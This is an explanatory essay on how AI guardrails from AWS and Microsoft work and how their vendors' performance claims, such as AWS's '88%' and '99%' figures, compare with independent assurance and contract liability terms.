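# When AI vendors certify their own guardrails: conflicts of interest and independent assurance

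## What a guardrail is and who vouches for it

A guardrail is software around an AI model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and blocks, edits or flags those that break a policy. Companies that sell AI models and the hosting to run them, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, also supply guardrails. Such a company is a *vendor*, and the business that deploys the product is the *buyer*. *Assurance* is evidence and a stated conclusion that a product meets a stated requirement, given to someone who must rely on the product. Buyers need assurance that a guardrail works, and most of it comes from the vendor.

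### One request, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop runs a customer-service chatbot on Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out AI models. A customer writes that a table arrived broken, gives a home address and asks for a refund. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail checks the message against every policy the shop has switched on, running the checks in parallel to save time. If the message triggers any policy, the customer receives a refusal that the shop wrote in advance, and the system discards the model's work. Otherwise, the guardrail checks the model's answer too. The customer receives that answer unchanged unless it breaks a policy, in which case the system either sends the standard refusal instead or masks the sensitive parts.

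AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of policy. Content filters look for hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and "prompt attacks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its instructions. The shop can also ban topics, ban particular words such as competitors' names, and hide personal data such as the customer's address. Of the last two kinds, one compares the answer with a source document and the other compares it with a set of logical rules. These two may matter most for a refund request, because a chatbot can invent a generous refund policy in polite language that passes the content filters.

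A content filter relies on a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a harmful category. Someone has to decide how high that estimate must be before the text is blocked. In Bedrock the buyer does this by choosing a filter strength. At the highest setting, the guardrail blocks a text even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The buyer can also run the guardrail in a "detect mode", which records what it finds but blocks nothing, to count its mistakes before going live. A newer interface, described in AWS's *Concepts*, only returns scores and leaves the blocking to the buyer's code.

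If the chatbot can issue the refund itself, it is an agent, and its guardrail has more to check. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers checkpoints for the user's message, the agent's call to a tool such as the payment system, the data the tool sends back, and the final output, though the two tool checkpoints are still in preview. An agent's guardrail completely overrides the one on the underlying model, so if a shop writes a new guardrail for its agent and leaves out the tool calls, nothing will scan them, even if the shop configured the model's guardrail carefully. Much of a guardrail's performance therefore depends on how the buyer configures it, and any single figure from the vendor describes only one of many possible configurations.

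### Counting the errors

Say the shop's chatbot receives 10,000 messages in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. The counts below are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any guardrail.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of harmful messages that the guardrail catches (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless messages that it blocks (99 of 9,900, or 1%). *Precision* is the share of blocked messages that are harmful (80 of 179, or about 45%). More than half of the blocked messages are harmless, despite the low false-alarm rate, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

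If the same guardrail, at the same setting, is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, it catches 80 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks one harmless one, so its precision rises to 99%. Accuracy, the share of all items that a guardrail handles correctly, can also mislead. In the shop's real traffic, this guardrail's accuracy is 98.8%, while a guardrail that blocked nothing would score 99%.

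Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends reporting them separately, because a wrongly blocked item takes up some of a reviewer's time while a missed one lets a real violation through. The guardrail in that study had a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 on 29 cases, meaning it caught 11 of 16 violations and blocked four clean drafts. Because many of the cases were designed to evade the guardrail's published list of patterns, these figures don't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

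There is also a trade-off between detection and false alarms, because lowering the threshold catches more harm but blocks more harmless requests. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, with a false-alarm rate close to zero. A vendor could truthfully advertise the low false-alarm rate and leave out the detection rate.

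The choice of test material may matter more than any of this. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, drew on more than 150 policy documents to build a test set covering eight fields, and ran 19 guardrails on it. Amazon's caught about 80% of the harmful items on cybersecurity and 27% of those based on the EU's AI Act. Microsoft's caught none of the harmful items on finance. That zero is partly a question of what the product is for, since Microsoft's four content categories are hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and fraud is none of these. Still, a bank that bought the product on the strength of a general safety figure would want to know. (Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, which sells AI security products of its own.)

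General guardrails can also fail on specialist language. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, and hiding one can misrepresent the asset. A general guardrail may misclassify the request as a question about hair. Several of the researchers work at KakaoBank, a South Korean bank, so a buyer's own staff partly built the guardrail they needed. On a test set labelled by experts, their guardrail beat a leading general one by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. However, the same team built both the model and the test, which is the same problem buyers face when vendors test their own guardrails.

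### Who can vouch

Makers of physical goods have long had terms for who vouches for a product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards bodies, classifies a check by who performs it. *Self-certification* is a vendor's own statement that its product meets a standard or reaches a level of performance; ISO/IEC calls the formal version a declaration. A buyer's own test is a second-party check, because the tester has an interest in using the product. In *third-party certification*, a body separate from both vendor and buyer issues a certificate against a published standard. In *accreditation*, a higher body confirms that the certifier is competent and impartial.

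A *commissioned test*, in which the vendor selects and pays an outside body, is harder to classify. If the vendor controls the outside body's work, ISO/IEC still count the test as the vendor's own. If the vendor only pays, the classification is less clear, because ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another party's control or authority and do not mention money. They define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. A tester can be free of the vendor's control and still want the vendor to hire it again. The same problem arises with auditors whom vendors pay for security certificates.

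A certificate also requires more than a test. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explain that testing produces information about a product, and somebody must then decide whether that information shows that the product meets the requirement. The resulting statement has a *scope*, meaning the products, settings, risks and dates it covers. In their example, a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord gives no confidence in the heating element. According to ISO/IEC, even a formal statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee by itself.

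Little of this system exists yet for AI. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government's technology department, DSIT, counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but described third-party firms as a relatively small part of it. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government treats accreditation of assurance firms as a longer-term goal, to follow professional certification for individuals. A first group of seven certification bodies, including BSI's certification arm, is nearing the end of AI assessments by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

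Vendors rarely issue a formal certificate for a guardrail. Instead, they publish technical documentation, trust and compliance pages, and figures such as AWS's "up to 88% accuracy" for its image and text filter. Buyers keep these on file in place of a certificate.

Vendors are more cautious in their documentation. Microsoft advises customers to do their own testing "in all cases". It trained and tested its text filters for the four harm categories in eight languages, and warns that detection and false alarms may vary in others. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails automatically, so a guardrail may change within months of a customer testing it. AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

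Even a test that the buyer runs can depend on the vendor. Microsoft sells an evaluation service in which one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacks the buyer's application and another grades the results. Microsoft checked the grader in-house against human labellers, using English samples and two sets of instructions that no longer matched. Agreement was high for self-harm and sexual content, and lower for violence and hate. Microsoft discloses all of this, and also that the hate measure does not cover disability, sexuality or religion. But a buyer who runs the service and passes the results to an auditor, as Microsoft suggests, is still relying on the vendor's own tool to measure the product.

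### Why the job falls to the vendor

Part of the explanation is that vendors have access their customers lack. With a closed model, only the vendor can examine the internals. The vendor also sees far more traffic than any customer, while the furniture shop sees only its own 10,000 messages. Microsoft, for example, monitors its Azure OpenAI service for use that breaks its terms, so it can notice an attack that spreads from one customer to the next.

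Demand also plays a part. Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, as the trade association techUK observes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, and investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask them for evidence. A procurement officer with a form to fill in will turn to whoever can supply an answer soonest, which is nearly always the vendor.

Vendors have a commercial reason to vouch for their guardrails. Microsoft wrote in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that its customers, like Microsoft itself, had found that "building trustworthy AI is good for business". In *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that Anthropic had gained business customers partly because its models were perceived to have stronger guardrails, and that some observers suspected OpenAI of releasing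 free safety tools to reduce that advantage. The perception may well have been correct, but few of those customers were in a position to check.

That is because customers cannot judge a guardrail's quality even after using it. Economists call such products "credence goods"; car repairs are another example. False alarms come to light because blocked customers complain, but misses stay hidden. In the example above, 20 of the 9,821 messages that went through were harmful, so an employee who read 500 of them at random would expect to find about one. Even a careful reader would fail to recognize some harmful messages. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, note that misleading financial advice or unintended discrimination can look entirely normal to a filter. They urge buyers to ask what a guardrail doesn't cover and what evidence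 shows that it works reliably. All three work at Luminos.AI, an AI risk company, so they too gain if buyers feel underprotected, but their questions are sensible.

### A conflict of interest without a villain

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The conflict exists even if nobody's judgement is swayed. The document stresses that financial interests are usually legitimate, that small ones can be enough to sway a decision, and that people may not notice the influence on themselves.

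For a guardrail, the primary interest is an accurate account of how well the product works, and the secondary interest is the sale. A vendor that offers a figure as evidence for others to rely on is doing an assessor's job as well as a seller's. The defense that nobody expects a seller to be impartial is therefore less convincing for such a figure than for advertising.

The committee also considered two common replies from people with conflicts of interest. The first is that they would never let money affect their judgement. Outsiders cannot verify this, because the work involves many small decisions and motives are hard to discern, especially those of institutions. The second is that critics should judge the result and ignore the interests behind it. But most people who depend on the result cannot judge it, and those who can may be able to do so only after it has caused harm.

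Guardrail testing is full of small decisions of this kind, and any of them can tilt the picture that a buyer receives:

- **Test data.** In the furniture shop's invented figures, equal numbers of harmful and harmless items turned a precision of 45% into 99%.
- **Metric.** In the same figures, accuracy made a guardrail that misses one harmful message in five look nearly perfect.
- **Threshold.** A vendor can test detection at a strict setting and false alarms at a lenient one, though no customer can run both at once.
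- **Scope.** A result in English on hate and violence implies little about fraud in Polish.
- **Publication.** A team that runs ten tests and publishes the best two has written nothing false.

An honest engineer could defend most of these choices individually. For example, researchers often use balanced test sets because harmful messages are rare and a random sample would contain too few of them to measure. The worry is that there are many close calls, each made by people whose employer benefits if it goes one way.

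### The case for the vendor

Vendors have good arguments for testing their own products, starting with expertise. The people who built a classifier know where it is likely to break, and large vendors test on a scale that few outsiders could match. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and more than 100 operations in 2025 by its "red team", staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. These figures measure effort and don't include a detection rate, but they make it hard to argue that vendors test carelessly or only for show.

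A vendor's second advantage is speed. Microsoft processed more than 11,000 submissions to its security response centre in 2025 and has written incident plans for 13 topics. When AWS improves a filter, every customer gets the improvement automatically. An outside certifier can report a fault but has to leave the repair to the vendor, and its certificate becomes a little more out of date with each repair.

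Vendors can also point to their reputations. A company that sells hosting to thousands of businesses would lose far more from a public failure than it could gain from one flattering number. This is probably true of failures that make the news. The argument is weaker for ordinary misses, which go unnoticed or which buyers blame on their own settings, because reputation restrains a seller only to the extent that customers can find out what went wrong.

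Vendors also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because detailed test results can show attackers which weaknesses to exploit. When OpenAI published the full workings of two of its safety classifiers in 2025, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told Nolan that this could help attackers as well as defenders. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted the short-term harm but expected openness to produce stronger defences in the long run. Neither view gives a vendor much reason to withhold a false-alarm rate, or the date and language of a test.

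Outside assurance depends on the vendor's own testing. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes that suppliers often have a third party evaluate their test results, and that regulations in some US industries require an accredited body to do so. Without the vendor's records, an auditor of a guardrail would have to start from nothing, with less access and less time than the vendor. The open question is whether anyone else should check the vendor's testing before a buyer relies on it.

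ANSI's guidance suggests that the answer depends on the use. A supplier's declaration may be enough where the market allows it, the risks of non-compliance are low, penalties deter violations, and customers have an efficient way to seek redress. Where the risks are high, ANSI considers third-party testing appropriate. The furniture shop's refund chatbot probably meets the low-risk condition, but a hospital's would not. The conditions on penalties and redress are harder for either to meet, because a buyer has to notice a failure and trace it to the guardrail before claiming anything from the vendor.

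## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: performance figures from the seller

AWS promotes the furniture shop's guardrail with two figures. According to the product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the content filters help customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content", meaning text and images. Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answer with a set of logical rules, identify correct answers "with up to 99% accuracy". The page describes no test behind either figure. A buyer who looks into the 99% figure will find a research paper by AWS staff with full tables of results, but will find much less about the 88% figure.

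### The 88% figure

When AWS launched its image filters on 28 March 2025, it used 88% as a detection rate, the share of harmful content that the product helps customers block. The figure appears with this meaning in AWS's launch notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), and in the headline of a longer AWS post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry-leading safeguards* (2025). In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* gave the same number as "up to 88% accuracy".

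Accuracy is a different measure, because it also counts the harmless items that a filter correctly lets through. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, a filter with 88% accuracy might catch 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly block 19 of the harmless ones, or catch 80 and wrongly block four. A children's charity would probably prefer the first filter, and a busy shop the second. AWS may well have been describing a single result loosely, but a buyer cannot tell which description is right.

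The product page, the launch notice and the April post all omit the test set, its size, the test date, the false-alarm rate and the filter strength used. All three call the safeguards "industry-leading" without naming a competitor or giving a score for comparison. The April post also includes a demonstration with the misconduct filter set to high, in which the guardrail blocked a diagram of ways around a company's network security and a written request for the same thing. This is decent evidence that the filter handles pictures as well as words, but two items are too few to estimate a rate.

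Small tests give less precise results. If AWS measured 88% on 200 harmful items, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 92%. With 5,000 items, the range would shrink to roughly 87% to 89%. A bank comparing AWS's 88% with a rival's 85% would need to know how many items AWS tested.

AWS's documentation gives part of the scope. According to *Block harmful images with content filters*, the image filters cover the same categories as the text filters and do not support images with embedded video. Microsoft lists eight languages for its own text filters, so a customer whose users write in another language knows to run its own test. AWS gives no such language information for its 88% figure.

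### What "up to" allows

If a vendor's filter catches 80% of harmful prompts and the vendor runs ten separate tests of 200 prompts each, the results will scatter around 80% by chance. Their standard deviation, a measure of that scatter, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. The best of ten results is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 84%. With fifty tests, the best would be about 86%. The vendor could then truthfully advertise "up to 84%" or "up to 86%", although it should expect 80% if it repeated its best test on fresh prompts.

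There is no evidence that AWS arrived at 88% this way. The example shows that readers can't tell from the phrase whether a result is typical or lucky.

Real differences between categories widen the gap further. A filter that catches 88% of violent images but only 40% of misconduct images can still be described as blocking "up to 88%". Amazon's results varied this much between fields in the test by Kang and colleagues.

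A vendor has an honest reason to write "up to", because performance depends on the customer's settings and traffic, and a flat 88% would promise too much. But a table of results by category and filter strength would also show that performance varies, and would tell the buyer far more. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* states that another check, which compares answers with source documents, filters "over 75%" of invented responses. A minimum like this is more useful to a buyer than a maximum, although this figure also comes without a test set.

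### From a written policy to a verdict

The buyer starts setting up Automated Reasoning checks by uploading a document such as a staff handbook. Language models then split the text into passages, pick out the statements that logic can express, and write each one as a formal rule. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describe this process in detail in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

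AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives a simple example. A handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months. The rule becomes:

isFullTime **and** tenureMonths > 12 **⇒** eligibleForParentalLeave

Each of the three names is a variable, with a plain English description of when the models should use it. The buyer can inspect the rules, correct them and run test questions. AWS also generates a report that links each rule to its source sentences and scores how faithfully the rules represent the document.

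Suppose an employee writes that they work full-time and have been with the company for 18 months, and asks whether they can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Before the employee sees that answer, several language models independently translate the exchange into the policy's variables. The premises are that isFullTime is true and tenureMonths is 18, and the claim is that eligibleForParentalLeave is true. The version that An and colleagues tested used three models and by default required all three to agree on the meaning. If the models disagree, the system reports that the translation is ambiguous.

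The last step uses a *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. It combines the premises with the policy's rules and looks for a case in which the claim is false. If no such case exists, the claim follows from the rules and the verdict is "valid". If the claim can never be true, the verdict is "invalid". Often the claim could be true or false depending on something nobody mentioned, and the system then returns "satisfiable" with an example of each. A fourth verdict, "impossible", means the premises contradict the rules. In the parental leave case, 18 is more than 12, so the verdict is "valid".

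According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the feature reports a verdict on each answer but never blocks one, so the buyer's own software has to handle the result. AWS suggests serving valid answers and either rewriting the others or asking the user for more detail.

The solver can catch mistakes that language models overlook. An and colleagues invented a park where entry costs $50, with a low-season price, a discount for older visitors, a processing fee, a tax, and credits sold for less than their face value. An older visitor with $35.40 asks if that will cover a low-season ticket, and a chatbot says no. Two of Anthropic's 2025 models checked the answer and agreed, because the price without credits is $35.75. The solver showed that the answer was wrong by finding that a visitor who first buys $15 of credit for $9 pays about $35.34.

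### Where the proof stops

When AWS previewed the feature in December 2024, it wrote in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that automated reasoning tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". That fairly describes the solver, but not the language models that translate text into the solver's input. AWS acknowledges in its documentation that this translation step "may contain errors", while the validation step is mathematically sound. An answer the solver finds valid is therefore guaranteed to follow from the policy only if the rules state the policy correctly and the translation captures what the chatbot said.

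The rules can be wrong from the start. An and colleagues converted Ryanair's refund policy, which begins with a general rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund. Exceptions appear further down, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic conversion recorded both rules but did not treat the second as an exception to the first. When a chatbot correctly told such a passenger that they could have a refund, the system returned "impossible". This error was on the cautious side, and it led the researchers to the conflicting rules. The policy was also unclear about whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can still claim, which no software could settle.

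The models can also mistranslate the answer. If the description of tenureMonths is vague, they may not convert "two years" into 24 months. Omissions are more worrying because the solver cannot check anything the variables leave out. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may mark the sentence as valid. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, and AWS tells customers to treat such items as a warning.

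Agreement between models reduces these errors but cannot exclude them, because several models can misread a sentence in the same way. Acar and Goldweber (2026), also at AWS, studied this problem for cloud security rules in *Safe Autoformalization*. A sentence such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" has several possible translations, some much stricter than others. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe result in 25% of the 20 cases that experts judged. Their own method was safe in all 20, but on a further 152 statements they confirmed three unsafe results, which they regard as a minimum. The study shows that a majority of models can agree on the wrong meaning, but the 25% figure cannot be assumed to apply to Automated Reasoning checks, which by default require unanimity and serve a different purpose.

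AWS discloses other limits. The checks work only in US English, don't detect attempts to manipulate the model, and ignore text unrelated to the policy. AWS also tells financial firms that automated reasoning cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit subjective decisions. For example, a rule that lets a shop refund a customer "where reasonable" would be hard to check this way.

### The 99% figure

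AWS has described the 99% figure in several ways. Its launch notice of 6 August 2025, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". A longer AWS post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), describes it as "verification accuracy". Neither page names a test set, a confidence threshold or a competing method. The longer post demonstrates the checks on a mortgage policy, and all the trial questions pass. The post's only outside endorsement comes from the consultancy PwC, AWS's partner for the launch.

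A hypothetical case shows why the wording matters. A chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. The check approves 200 answers, and 198 of those are correct. Its precision is 99%, so a buyer can rely on an approval. But it fails to approve the other 602 correct answers, so its recall is only about 25%. If the seller called this "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", many buyers would expect the check to approve 792 of the 800 correct answers. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all answers it classifies correctly, is about 40%.

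An and colleagues use another measure, *soundness*, which is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. Decisions include every answer that the check declined to approve. In the hypothetical case there are two wrong approvals in 1,000 decisions, so soundness is 99.8%. A check can raise this score by approving fewer answers, and one that approved nothing would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge this and report recall next to soundness.

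The test started with ConditionalQA, an existing set of questions about policy documents with answers that people had marked. The researchers created wrong answers by removing conditions from correct ones, reversing conditions, or merging contradictory ones. This gave 377 valid and 186 invalid examples. They ran each one three times, for 1,689 decisions in total, and compared the product with other methods.

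| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Approved | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's check, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 179 | 10 |
| AWS's check, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 205 | 14 |
| AWS's check, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 344 | 27 |
| Language model as judge, three votes, all agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 396 | 30 |
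| Language model as judge, extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 671 | 49 |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 76 | 1 |

At its strictest setting, the product exceeds 99% soundness and approves about one in seven correct answers. Roughly one in 18 of the answers it approves is wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 42.4%, lower than the 67% that a program would score by approving every answer. Soundness is the only figure near 99% reported for that setting, so the advertised "accuracy" may be soundness. AWS has not confirmed this. Its marketing pages don't cite the paper, whose first version (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) appeared three months after the launch.

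How the product compares with simpler methods depends on the measure. The judge with extended reasoning is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, which simply reads the policy and judges the answer. It made almost five times as many wrong approvals as AWS's check and missed the 99% soundness target. But it also approved almost four times as many answers, its approvals were nearly as reliable (92.7% correct against 94.4%), and it recognized more than half of the correct answers. A buyer who ranked the methods by precision and recall might well choose the judge.

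The researchers defend soundness on practical grounds. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. An unapproved answer does little harm, because the chatbot can revise it or pass it to a person. This argument is reasonable for an operator planning its overall risk. But an employee who reads an approved answer about parental leave wants to know whether that answer is right, and precision measures how often approved answers are right. Soundness alone is also a low bar. On this test, a program that approved 45 answers at random would get about 15 of them wrong and still score 99.1%.

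The test may understate the product's performance in one respect, because a third of the test answers were wrong and a good chatbot would make fewer mistakes. If 95% of a chatbot's answers were correct and the check made errors at the same rates as in the test, about 99.4% of the check's approvals would be right. That is a big assumption, and the researchers note that their artificially altered answers may not resemble real chatbots' mistakes. The sample is also smaller than it looks because each example ran three times, so the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four examples.

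Even 99% may be too low for an agent that acts many times in a row. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a similar point when he launched AWS Greenlight in December 2026. He calculated that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If errors are independent, an agent with a 1% error rate has about the same chance of completing 100 steps. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Greenlight also uses automated reasoning, but to block an agent's tool calls when they break a company's rules.

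### What the customer has to supply

The software wrote the rules behind all the results in the table, without human correction. The researchers also spent several hours revising the rules for Ryanair's refund policy and tested both versions on 62 items. Before the revision, the check approved 13 answers, two of them wrongly. Afterwards it approved 20, all correctly, and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. The improvement is encouraging, but only about a third of the items were new to the revised rules, and 20 approvals without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

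Feedback from the check also helps. With policies from six businesses, the researchers had a language model rewrite its rejected answers using the solver's explanations. After three rounds, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46%. Validity was measured by the check itself, so some rewritten answers may have passed without being correct. A separate experiment partly addresses this worry, using 14 questions in ConditionalQA that the source documents cannot answer. After ten rounds of rewriting, an answer to one of these questions had passed AWS's check, compared with nine for the three-vote judge and all 14 for three less strict methods.

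These experiments support a statement in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026): "The quality of validation results depends on how well a policy is defined." AWS was candid to publish this alongside a claim of 99%. The same notice introduced tools that help customers improve their rules.

AWS deserves credit for the paper as a whole, which includes the raw counts of every kind of error, the instructions for the competing judge, a delay of 5 to 15 seconds per answer, and an unflattering recall figure. An outsider can recalculate the results, as in the comparisons above. Repeating the test is harder because AWS has not released its altered version of ConditionalQA, though the paper explains how the researchers made it. The researchers declare no competing interests. Their employer's name is on the first page, so they concealed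 nothing, but by the National Academies' definition, AWS staff who measure an AWS product have a conflict of interest.

Automated Reasoning checks also make errors easier to trace, which the percentages don't measure. When a content filter misses something, the buyer usually has only a score to examine. For every answer they judge valid, Automated Reasoning checks return the translation, the rules that supported the verdict and any text that the models could not translate. A customer who keeps these records can work out whether a wrong approval came from its own policy or from AWS's translation, even if the contract decides who pays for the error.

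## Microsoft and Pieces Technologies: what a seller owes when a safety claim fails

If a guardrail fails and somebody loses money, the vendor's standard contract leaves most of the loss with the buyer. Microsoft and AWS both promise to defend customers whose AI output infringes someone's copyright. For most other failures they owe at most a year's fees, and the customer may have to cover the vendor's legal costs. A bank might negotiate better terms, but a furniture shop will probably have to accept the standard ones. A state can also take action against a vendor over a misleading safety claim, as Texas did with the healthcare AI company Pieces Technologies in 2024.

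### The copyright promise

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's legal losses. Microsoft announced one for its Copilot assistants in September 2023 and later extended it to Azure OpenAI, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft announces Copilot Copyright Commitment* (2023) quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that because the company charges for its Copilots, "we should make this our problem" if their use creates legal issues.

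Suppose the furniture shop uses Azure OpenAI to write product descriptions. One description copies several paragraphs from a design magazine, and the magazine sues. Under the Customer Copyright Commitment in Microsoft's Product Terms of August 2026, Microsoft will defend the shop and pay any judgment or approved settlement if the shop meets five conditions. The shop must not have disabled or evaded the filters, and it must have had the right to use the material it gave the model. It must not have published text that it knew, or should have known, was likely to infringe. The claim must not concern a trademark. Finally, because customers can change Azure OpenAI's safety settings, the shop must have put in place every safeguard on a separate list.

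That list, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, first requires a "metaprompt", a standing instruction to the model not to infringe copyright. The shop must also test its application for copied content, deal with any significant copying it finds, and keep a report of the results. For open-ended writing, it must run two filters in blocking mode, one for protected text and one for jailbreaks (prompt attacks). For code, the protected-material filter may label matches instead of blocking them, if the shop complies with any licence the filter cites.

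If the magazine sues, the shop has to prove that it did all this and hand over its test report. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, warns that these duties apply even to customers who never change the default settings. A small business could easily assume that keeping the defaults exempts it.

Customers can choose an "asynchronous" filter, which lets text through while still checking it. If the filter flags a copied passage after the reader has seen it, Microsoft's indemnity doesn't cover the passage, and the buyer bears the loss. Oddly, the indemnity can still apply if the filter misses the passage altogether, so Microsoft may bear the loss in that case.

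An analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023) worried that the filter condition might serve as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. The risk is real, since Microsoft wrote the conditions and a customer may break one without realising. But no vendor could sensibly pay for copying by customers who had switched off the filter meant to prevent it. The conditions also do some good by giving buyers a financial reason to run the filters and test their own applications. Microsoft's idea of adequate evidence is a written test report, which it requires from the customer before it pays a claim, but the commitment gives the customer no right to a test report on Microsoft's filters.

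### Failures that stay with the buyer

Most guardrail failures have nothing to do with copyright. The shop's chatbot might invent a generous refund policy, which the guardrail lets through and the shop honours. The guardrail might block hundreds of genuine customers on a holiday weekend. Or the chatbot might falsely accuse a customer of fraud, and the customer might sue both the shop and Microsoft. The Copyright Commitment covers none of these cases, so the shop has to rely on the rest of the contract.

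In an undated copy of its Customer Agreement attached to a British government tender, Microsoft warrants only that a hosted service will meet its service level agreement. Such agreements usually promise a percentage of uptime and give customers credits for outages. A guardrail that stayed online but got every decision wrong could meet such a promise. Microsoft disclaims all other warranties as far as the law allows, including fitness for a particular purpose.

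Microsoft promises more for software that customers install themselves. For a year, it warrants that such software will perform substantially as documented, and if it doesn't, Microsoft will repair it, replace it or refund the price. A guardrail on Azure is a hosted service, so this warranty does not cover it. Even the uptime warranty excludes features in preview, which until recently included Microsoft's checks on an agent's tool calls.

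If the shop did prove a breach, the agreement would cap its damages at the subscription fees it paid for that product in the previous 12 months. If it paid $400 a month and lost $60,000 to the invented refund policy, it could recover at most $4,800. It would probably recover nothing for the holiday weekend, because the agreement excludes lost revenue and business interruption.

The fraud accusation could be the most expensive of the three. The shop has agreed to defend Microsoft against claims that its use of a product harmed a third party. The cap limits neither this duty nor Microsoft's duty to defend the shop against copyright claims. The buyer has some protection, because the cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the agreement preserves liability for fraudulent misrepresentation. A vendor that knowingly published a false detection rate could not rely on the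 cap, but the buyer would have to prove that the vendor knew the rate was false.

Hospitals get even less protection. Under the August 2026 Product Terms, a "High-Risk Use" is one in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. Customers undertake such uses at their own risk and must indemnify Microsoft, without limit, against resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. Microsoft gives fair warning that it did not design its online services for these uses. But ANSI's guidance calls for third-party testing where the risks are high, and those are the uses for which the contract gives buyers the least reason to rely on the vendor's word.

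Hiring the vendor's experts does not shift much of the risk either. Microsoft promises that its consultants will work with professional care, and it will redo the work or refund the price if they do not. But since August 2026, its default terms have offered no warranty on what the consultants leave behind, even if the customer paid for it. SAMexpert gives agents, prompts and proofs of concept as typical examples. If a Microsoft consultant configures the shop's chatbot badly, the shop can complain about the consultant's work, but Microsoft has not separately promised that the chatbot is fit to use.

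### Amazon's terms compared

AWS divides the risk in much the same way. In its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) provides its services "as is" and, as far as the law allows, makes no representations of any kind about them. Its Service Terms add an indemnity for intellectual property claims over the output of listed AI services.

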